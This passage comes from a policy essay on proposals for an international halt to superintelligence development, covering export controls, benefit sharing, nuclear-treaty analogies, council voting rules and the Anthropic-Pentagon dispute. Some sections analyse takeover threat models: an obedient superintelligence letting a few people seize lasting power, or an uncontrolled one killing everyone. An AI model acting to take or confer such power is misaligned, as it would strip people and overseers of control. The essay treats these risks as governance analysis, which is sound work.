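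The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that the order applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy. All six had been in the Framework's top tier, so being an ally did not exempt them. After two weeks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting its security. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

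The US order restricted who could use two finished Anthropic models, and Americans lost access only as a side effect. It did not forbid Anthropic from training successors to those models, and OpenAI and Google could carry on as before. The order was therefore much weaker than the pause safety experts had been requesting, though Albergotti (2026) suggested in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that it might be that pause.

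It was still a useful test of how the government handles an emergency. Anthropic thinks officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said this order did not meet that standard. Companies and governments abroad had even less information and no obvious way to appeal.

### Independent supply and the causes of the gap

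The June order gave other countries a new reason to build their own AI. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes an Indian debate that included a proposed fund of $5 billion a year and calls to use more open-source models. One year's funding would buy about 160,000 H100s at 2025 prices, not counting buildings or electricity. India would own those chips but would still have to buy them from an American company under American export rules. Open-weight models would protect India sooner, because a foreign government cannot switch off copies that Indian users have already downloaded.

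China has gone furthest in making its own chips. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the controls had encouraged Chinese rivals. Nvidia had an interest in getting them lifted. China had set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, so it would have pursued independence anyway. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy from domestic suppliers, but they also restricted those suppliers' access to the equipment they needed. Introl, which works on data centers, says the gap in computing power between the United States and China has widened.

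If the controls encourage a second supply of chips, countries that want an alternative to Nvidia would eventually benefit. A halt would become harder to enforce without China's cooperation, because the United States alone could no longer deny chips to a country. This may give advocates of a halt a reason to want an agreement soon.

Export controls explain much less of Africa's shortage of AI computing power. Kenya and Nigeria needed no American license for AI chips between 2022 and 2025, and the Framework's quotas never took effect. Yet South Africa was the only African country in either of the cloud-chip censuses by Lehdonvirta, Hawkins and Wu, so lack of money and unreliable electricity are probably bigger obstacles than licenses. The controls could still discourage investment by making future supply uncertain, but this effect would be hard to measure.

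American control over computing power therefore began with companies such as Nvidia and the cloud providers, and export rules later gave the government a way to use it. The November rule could now worsen the imbalance in Brazil and Southeast Asia, but it has been in force for less than three weeks, so nobody can yet measure its effect there.

### Whether the same officials would run a halt

Every American measure so far has left the leading American companies free to train larger models, whereas MIRI's draft would stop them too. Critics therefore cannot assume that a halt would have the same effects as the export controls. But a halt would still need many of the same tools to withhold chips from countries that refused to join.

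BIS would be the obvious agency to use them, because it already issues the licenses, maintains lists of restricted companies and enforces American rules on chips made abroad. It can also tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names this power as the most likely basis for the June order. Congress intended such letters for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

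A government that enforced a halt through the 2018 act would start with weaker checks than most American regulators face, which would worry civil libertarians. The act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public in advance, and BIS used that exemption for the January rule on H200s. It also exempts these rules from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, although people can still bring constitutional claims.

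Export law would probably not be enough to halt development in the United States, because it gives the Commerce Department no clear power to stop an American company with an American staff from training a model there. The June order shows how much officials can do by restricting foreign employees, but a lasting limit on domestic training would almost certainly need a new statute. Congress could use that statute to require published reasons, deadlines and appeals, and to extend the same protections to foreign chip buyers.

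The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has some experience enforcing limits on the United States itself. It administers the American rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention and helps international inspectors visit American chemical plants. Its mission statement combines treaty compliance with "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Under a halt, those duties could conflict if an inspector found that an American company had broken the rules. If Washington later withdrew from the agreement, BIS would still have the export controls it had used against other countries.

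## Whether sharing benefits and votes would answer the charge of exclusion

A government that distrusts American control of chips might still accept a halt if it got enough in return. What it would need depends on whether it lacks AI services, chips and the income they bring, objects to having no vote, or fears relying on a supplier that can cut it off. Most offers so far address only the first of these.

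Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. They distinguish this from a right to a say in governing the technology, so a country could receive all the benefits it was owed and still have no vote. One of their arguments, based on human rights, also loses its force once people's basic needs are met. It would support sending medical AI to Malawi, but would give little support to a Brazilian laboratory that wanted to build frontier models.

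### What advocates and researchers have offered

MIRI's draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members could generally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another. Buying chipmaking equipment would require the Executive Council's unanimous consent, because a country could build factories and then leave. Joining would not give a country the right to use models that others had trained.

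Scher and colleagues also count the freedom to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. Most countries already have that freedom. A Kenyan company can buy AI chips today without fearing that a foreign government will seize or sabotage them, so the agreement would offer Kenya a freedom that the agreement itself would otherwise take away. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar tactic, in which powerful states restrict a technology that would have spread anyway and then ease the restrictions in return for concessions. Advocates of a halt would answer that large clusters are too dangerous to leave uninspected. That may justify the rule, but the freedom to make and own chips would still not be a new benefit for these countries.

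Plan A promises other countries data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doesn't say how large that share would be, but he describes a citizen's dividend, apparently for Americans, that reaches $1.6 million a person in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices. If 340 million Americans gave up a tenth of that, eight billion people could each receive about $6,800 a year, several times the average income in the poorest countries. The forecast is extreme, but someone who believes it should expect even a small share to transform poor countries, and also worry about how anyone would make Washington pay.

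The research literature offers a wider choice. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing money. Each has practical problems:

- **Services.** In early 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model cost about $18, or 17% of average monthly output per person in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen quickly since then, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access.
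- **Compute.** Governments could pool chips or subsidize cloud computing. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities with a mandate to serve developing countries, partly financed by development banks.
- **Skills.** Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. MIRI's draft would also forbid members to teach banned research, so training programs could produce people who apply models but not people who build better ones.
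- **Money.** Recipients could spend it on whatever they needed most. But in 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

Proposals also differ on why anyone should share benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested offering safe AI to countries that accepted stricter rules, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* makes a similar case to the US government. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) combines such incentives with limits on trade in AI products with uncertified states. In all three, benefits are part of a deal. Sastry and colleagues mention another reason to share them, that everyone bears some of the risk from AI. The difference matters when a country refuses to sign, because it would lose any benefits offered for joining, but its people would still be owed a share for being exposed to the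 risk.

### The nuclear bargain

The closest historical test is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires countries that can help them develop it to provide that help. Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

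Governments have partly kept the promise of peaceful help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assists about 150 countries and territories in areas such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. It asks for a little over €90 million a year in voluntary contributions to its main fund for this work, or roughly €600,000 per recipient. Some countries gained much more through trade. South Korea, for example, bought foreign reactors, learned to build its own and later sold four to the United Arab Emirates.

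Suppliers have been much less willing to share enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The Emirates gave up both in a 2009 agreement with the United States. MIRI's draft treats chips and chipmaking equipment in much the same way, since a country could buy chips fairly easily but would need special permission to make them.

The promise on disarmament has a worse record. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, about 70,000 in 1986, and has roughly 12,000 now. Most of the reduction came with the end of the Cold War, and all five recognized nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons.

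Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best source of leverage in 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and members extended it partly in return for a commitment to conclude a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban the next year, but the United States has not ratified it and it has not taken effect. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

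India took part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. Indian officials called it discriminatory because it bound countries without nuclear weapons while letting five others keep and enlarge their arsenals. India also had a security reason, since it had lost a war to China in 1962, China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and India could not get a guarantee of protection that it trusted.

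In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export rules. In 2008 they exempted India from one of the central rules, which gave it access to much of the civilian trade that other countries had renounced nuclear weapons to get.

India's case should worry anyone designing benefits for a halt, because recipients could divert shared equipment to a forbidden project and an important enough country could gain by refusing to join. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nearly all the others have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades despite its unequal terms. Many never wanted a bomb and were safer because their neighbors didn't have one. An unequal halt might last for similar reasons if governments came to fear a neighbor's superintelligence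 as much as a neighbor's bomb.

### Where the comparison fails

Under a full halt, no country would be allowed to have a superintelligence. The United States and China would have to renounce it along with Kenya and Brazil, so India's main objection to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would apply much less to a halt. In this respect, MIRI's draft is considerably fairer than that treaty.

But the leading countries would keep more chips and stronger models, and MIRI's draft has no equivalent of Article VI to make them reduce that advantage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data suggesting that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. The Executive Council could limit chip production to replacing old chips and expanding modestly. If the replacements went to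 the present owners, those shares would hardly change during the halt.

Negotiators could write a counterpart to Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that shifts computing power toward countries other than the United States and China. Suppose chips last five years and total computing power stays constant. If a quarter of all replacement chips went to these other countries, their share of computing power would rise from 10% to 25% in five years. Inspectors would have more places to visit, and someone would have to pay for the chips. But this commitment would be easier to check than Article VI's promise to negotiate in good faith, because inspectors would already be counting chips.

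The nuclear treaty also protects its weaker members better in some ways. An amendment to it binds only the countries that ratify it, whereas the Executive Council could amend MIRI's agreement for everyone. A country can leave the nuclear treaty on three months' notice, and the text does not require it to give up its reactors. Under MIRI's draft, a departing country would have to give twelve months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

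Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the stricter exit rule. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. But the rule also makes the infrastructure more like a loan. A country whose hospitals and tax offices had come to depend on those chips would find it very hard to leave, even if the council changed the rules in ways the country had never accepted.

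### Depending on a supplier

Reactors usually run for a year or more between refuelings, but a provider can cut off an AI service within seconds, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Local hardware would not necessarily prevent this. MIRI's draft allows for remote controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips if inspectors could not verify compliance, so Washington and Beijing might be able to shut down a data center in Kigali. Both would have to agree to do so, which gives Rwanda some protection from either one alone.

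Dennis and colleagues list flexibility as an advantage of sharing compute through the cloud, because providers can adjust or withdraw access as needed. But they also warn that powerful states could threaten to withdraw access once a country relied on it. If a provider broke its promise of access, the country could be worse off than if it had never been promised any, because it might have neglected to build anything of its own.

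Falling prices do not remove this danger. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, but argues that cheap services only shift countries' dependence from scarce hardware to foreign platforms.

The table compares how the main kinds of sharing would affect each complaint.

| What a country receives | Lack of goods | Lack of a vote | Dependence |
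|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidized AI services | Helps quickly where people have internet access | No effect | Increases it |
| Local data centers | Helps where electricity is reliable | Adds some bargaining power | Depends on who can disable the chips |
| Downloadable models | Helps, if the country has chips to run them | No effect | Reduces it |
| Money | Helps, and the recipient can choose how | No effect | Continues unless the country invests it in alternatives |
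| Technical training | Helps slowly | Prepares officials to negotiate | Reduces it somewhat |
| A binding vote | No direct effect | Answers it | Reduces it only if the vote covers supply |

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends contractual safeguards and portable workloads, so that a customer can move its software to another provider. Portability helps only if another provider will serve the customer, and Washington and Beijing could jointly prevent that.

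The nuclear industry has a partial remedy for supply cutoffs. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, enough for one large reactor, for member states whose normal supply fails for political or other non-commercial reasons. An AI equivalent could store copies of approved models in a neutral country, with chips to run them if a supplier cut off a customer that was obeying the rules. It would work better under a halt than during a race, because the stored models would not soon be obsolete. The custodian would have to protect the models from theft, and their owners would have to agree to hand over copies.

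Wealthier countries have stronger options. Forethought discusses a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in return for access to its best AI. The middle powers could demand kill switches on American data centers in case Washington withdrew access. This might suit the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, which have important companies in the chip supply chain, but Malawi has nothing similar to withhold. Scher and colleagues mention an arrangement that could include more countries, in which the leading powers would put key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it if a power left the agreement.

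Middle powers could also pool their money and build more of their own AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that governments act as reliable customers for new suppliers. Both approaches address dependence more directly than aid does. Under MIRI's limits, though, such a partnership could not train a rival to the leading models.

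### Votes that would carry weight

Dennis and colleagues suggest that "Sharing Governance" could itself be a form of benefit-sharing. They cite a UN study of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven and 118 countries belonged to none. But membership alone would not give those countries much influence. Under MIRI's draft agreement, every member could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the Executive Council could ignore the recommendations. If a small country accused the United States of misusing force under the agreement, the council would decide the case, and the United States could block a finding against itself.

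Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections. The resemblance is slight, because the IAEA board has 35 members, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a better model for sharing both benefits and power. If its members cannot reach consensus on tightening an existing control, they can tighten it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The result binds even those who voted against it. Developing countries received extra time to comply and help from a fund that has approved more than $4 billion, and they hold half the seats on the committee that runs it. The protocol also restricts trade with outsiders, as MIRI's agreement would, and every UN member has joined.

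The comparison is limited because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned substances, so governments gave up relatively little. Superintelligence has no harmless substitute, and the United States and China would be giving up what each regards as a possible source of decisive power. They would probably refuse to let a hundred smaller countries outvote them.

Powerful countries have a mixed record of joining treaties under which others can outvote them. President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, partly because other countries could outvote the United States on deep-sea mining. Negotiators changed the mining rules in 1994 and reserved a council seat for the United States, but the Senate has still not approved the treaty. The United States and China did both join the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 41-member council has no vetoes. If one member demands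 a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. However, Congress authorized the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and no country has ever requested a surprise inspection.

A voting rule could give smaller states real weight without letting them outvote either power. Suppose a council had fifteen members and a decision needed nine votes, including those of the United States and China. The two powers would need the votes of at least seven of the other thirteen members, so any seven of the thirteen could block a decision. Similarly, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have vetoes, but they still need at least four of the ten elected members to pass a resolution.

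Advocates of a halt may worry that letting more countries block decisions would slow the council down in an emergency. Negotiators could let those countries block only decisions to relax the training limits or end the halt. The head of the technical body could still tighten the limits immediately for thirty days, as MIRI's draft already allows, and the two powers could extend the tighter limits on their own. Scher and colleagues want the limits to withstand short-term pressure to relax them, and requiring more countries to consent would help.

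A vote on lifting the halt would also matter most to countries that would never build a superintelligence but would share the danger. No voting rule could stop two nuclear powers that had both decided to go ahead, but if other countries had a vote, the two would have to break the agreement openly. Under MIRI's draft, they could amend it instead.

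## Whether a halt or a race concentrates more power

Giving smaller countries a vote would restrain the United States and China, but it would do little for people who fear their own government. Advocates of a halt reply more generally that if the race continues, a few people will end up with far more power than any inspector would have.

### MIRI's reply and Plan A's

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralized AI infrastructure and the monitoring of training runs and researchers, but they think the race is more dangerous. On the present course, they expect a private company to build the first superintelligence, possibly in partnership with government agencies and with very little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might be able to make their position permanent. A halt would give everyone else time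 to build institutions that could prevent this.

The figure of one to ten is a guess. Hundreds of people worked on GPT-4 alone, and a chief executive who tried to seize power today would need many such people to cooperate. But employees can restrain a company only as long as it needs them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists AI replacing human workers among the likely causes of such a seizure, along with feedback loops in AI development that give one group a large lead. Soldiers and civil servants can also refuse orders, and AI could replace many of them too.

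In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo also argued that an American president could not use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, because they are of little use in domestic politics. He said superintelligence would be useful for almost anything, including defeating opponents at home.

MIRI's reply fits a little awkwardly with the rest of its case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built by current methods to kill everyone, in which case nobody would control it. The one to ten rulers would appear only if a company managed to control its superintelligence, and MIRI expects companies to fail at that. MIRI can consistently warn of both outcomes, since either would be terrible, but the argument about power should matter most to people who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI.

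A halt would also put very few people in charge. MIRI's Executive Council would start with two governments, and in an emergency two leaders might make the decisions. Under a halt, a president could close data centers and have officials question researchers, but would still need millions of people to run the country, while someone who controlled a superintelligence might not. This difference is the best argument for MIRI's side of the comparison. However, governments under a halt would keep their existing models, which can already help with surveillance.

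Plan A addresses the concentration of power more directly. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the plan is meant to prevent a scenario in which one company wins the race, as Google won internet search, but collects the income that now goes to workers throughout the economy. Its government then gradually merges with it or seizes it, or the company overthrows the government. Ordinary people have little influence over any of this.

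Plan A aims to limit concentration through a shared ceiling and published research, which it expects to produce about ten companies near the frontier by 2035. If nine rivals each had a quarter of the leader's compute, the minimum in the forecast, the leader would have about 31% of the group's total, and no company could easily dominate. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing. But Plan A would spread access to AI more widely than authority over it, because all the companies would work under a ceiling that depended mainly on Washington and Beijing.

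Some supporters of a halt apply the same argument to countries. They expect whoever builds superintelligence first to stop everyone else from following, by force if necessary. Such a monopoly could restrict other countries more than nuclear non-proliferation did, because it could limit their ability to invent things and not just their access to a weapon. A Kenyan government that resented MIRI's training limit might resent the winner's rules even more, and it would have no treaty to invoke against them.

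### Who has power over AI now

Critics of security enforcement also think that too few people control AI today. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that challengers such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not open up the market, because they came to depend on investment from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the American government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The two figures cover different activities, so they are only a rough guide to who directs the work.

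The leading companies also have better AI than they sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and whether to train any more at all.

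Keeping a dangerous model private may protect the public, but it also leaves a few companies as the only users of the best AI. A race can therefore concentrate power even when those involved try to be careful. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. MIRI's draft would stop new training from widening the gap between these companies and everyone else, but it would not close the gap. Kokotajlo wants other companies and the public to catch up. He told Rodriguez and Cox that it would be better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, the opposite of what they are doing now.

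### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government may treat an AI company when there is no halt. The company's models were already running on classified networks, but its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to give up either exception.

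According to Amodei, officials had threatened to drop the company and to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had ever received. They had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the removal of the safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential.

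The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. In posts quoted in Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (2026), he said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Pentagon was asking only to use the technology for "all lawful purposes". But the two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. Like Guariglia in his testimony to Congress, Amodei was worried about AI combining personal records that agencies can legally buy without a warrant, and a promise to obey the law offers little protection against that.

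The Pentagon carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in California. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them.

The other case concerned a separate designation under a different law, and Anthropic lost it in September by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that the company might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions. On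 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Nobody was enforcing a halt when the Pentagon made these demands, so critics cannot assume that a race would keep security agencies out of AI. But many of the same officials would help run an American halt, so critics can reasonably cite the dispute as a sign of how those officials would treat a treaty's privacy rules. The dispute is a reason to distrust the government whether there is a halt or a race. It also shows some value in having private companies that can publicly refuse a demand and sue the government.

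In *Locked Down*, Leicht (2026) expects the American security agencies to take control of frontier AI gradually, with or without a treaty. The government has already stopped Anthropic from widening access to one restricted program and told OpenAI to delay releasing a series of models. A recent executive order assigns the National Security Agency to define which models are a national-security matter. Leicht thinks this control could last, because a government could use the best AI to monitor chips and stay ahead of everyone else.

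A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post predicted a faster route, in which politicians competing to look tough on AI take over the companies. If either prediction is right, the security state would become involved in AI even without a halt. A halt might still give officials powers they would otherwise lack, such as authority over what researchers may study.

### The same plan without its safeguards

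The most serious answer to the advocates came from a commenter under the LessWrong review of Plan A. The commenter argued that for any plan that avoids an AI disaster and also spreads power (Plan X), there will be a very similar plan (X*) with the same controls but without the parts that spread power. Whoever carries out the plan would have more power under X*, so the commenter thought it would always be rational for them to choose it.

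Two examples are Plan A without its privacy rules and the version Alexander feared, which would ban open-weight models but impose no duty to publish research.

The AI Futures Project expects the leading American companies to oppose Plan A, because without it power would go to them by default. It hopes for support from governments that would otherwise lose the race, such as China's. The commenter replied that China would have just as much reason to prefer X*, because a government that feared losing the race would want a share of the power and could get it from Washington without giving any to the public.

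Kokotajlo answered that there are degrees of concentration, and that several governments sharing control, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. The reviewer doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much say, since China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it. Kokotajlo's answer is still fair if the alternative is a dictator, but it is weaker if the alternative is several competing companies under imperfect laws.

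The commenter goes too far in saying "always", because that treats everyone who carries out a plan as a single actor. A legislature might insist on published research because it distrusts the president, and a company in second place might want research published so it can catch up. A safeguard has a good chance of surviving if removing it would hurt someone who is able to resist.

The commenter thought only Plan S, the long shutdown, could avoid concentrating power. But Plan S also has an X*, in which the two governments close everyone else's data centers and keep a joint military project.

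### Which safeguards would last

Inspectors from a rival power are probably the hardest safeguard to remove. If Washington started training a secret model, Beijing would be in danger, so Beijing would push hard to keep its inspectors in American data centers. Both powers would have to agree before the inspections could end.

Inspectors would not defend the rest of the agreement as firmly. Plan A's privacy rules are weak because neither power would risk its own data centers to enforce them, and the plan's rule on publishing research is weak for the same reason.

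Governments cannot undo what a company in Seoul has already learned from published research about how an American laboratory trains its models, but they can stop future publication. The two powers could still show their research to each other in secret, which would give each the assurance it wanted while the public and every other country lost access. Leicht warns that this kind of secrecy can grow. Once officials classify the important information, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make policy, and outsiders cannot see the evidence they would need to disagree.

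Courts are hard to abolish, but judges may defer to the government on security. Anthropic could afford to sue, and after seven months it had one ruling in its favor and one against. Someone whose conversations an agency secretly read might never find out. A loss in court can also discourage other companies from resisting. When it asked for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

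Promises that benefit only the public or weaker countries would be the easiest to drop. They include zero data retention, a share of the wealth from AI and a narrow definition of forbidden research.

Advocates could strengthen these promises by giving others the means to defend them. Leicht suggests involving civilian agencies, protecting whistleblowers and relying on outside organizations to evaluate models, so that intelligence agencies are not the only ones with expertise. He also wants Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one, because he expects a late law, passed in a hurry like the PATRIOT Act, to give the executive too much power.

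### What the comparison depends on

The advocates' reply is much stronger if superintelligence is likely soon. If a continued race had a 50% chance of producing it within twenty years, and a small group would then have a 30% chance of taking lasting control, the risk from this route would be 15%. If the chance of superintelligence were only 2%, the risk would be 0.6%, and even a modest danger of abuse by inspectors could outweigh it. These numbers are illustrative, but people with such different forecasts will reach different conclusions about a halt even if they agree about everything else.

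According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to the plan was that superintelligence is not coming any time soon. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A until the danger is much clearer. Waiting reduces the risk of an unnecessary halt, but governments would then be writing the rules during a crisis, when Leicht expects them to give the most power to the executive. Legislators could reduce that problem by agreeing now on limits and appeals that would take effect only if a halt began.

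The risk of abuse also grows with the length of a halt. If there were a 2% chance each year that officials would start a lasting abuse of emergency powers, the risk would be about 10% over Plan A's five-year pause and 33% over twenty years, which is closer to the length MIRI has in mind. A halt would add less risk than these figures suggest, because officials could also abuse their powers during a race.

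A halt that only delayed the race would add the risk from the halt to the risk from the race. With the same invented numbers, twenty years of emergency powers followed by a 15% risk from the race would give a total risk of about 43%. Scher and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the halt producing better institutions as well as better science. Their reply is stronger on how long each concentration of power could last, because people might never be able to remove a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, whereas Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records.

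Supporters and critics of a halt often compare it with different things. Critics tend to compare it with life today, in which nobody inspects data centers for forbidden training. Alexander argues that anyone who rejects Plan A should explain what they would do instead about companies gaining too much power. He is right that things cannot stay as they are in 2026, since companies and governments are already gaining power over AI.

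But advocates should hold their own plans to the same standard. The likely alternative to a race is a halt as real officials would run it, perhaps without the planned privacy rules, rather than the halt described in MIRI's draft or Plan A's scenario. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project itself gives only a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. Critics also don't need a complete plan of their own to show that a plan would make matters worse.

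Some reforms would help under either a halt or a race. Guariglia's proposed limit on buying personal data would, if Congress adopted it, close the gap Amodei described, whether the officials using the AI were competing with China or enforcing a treaty with China.
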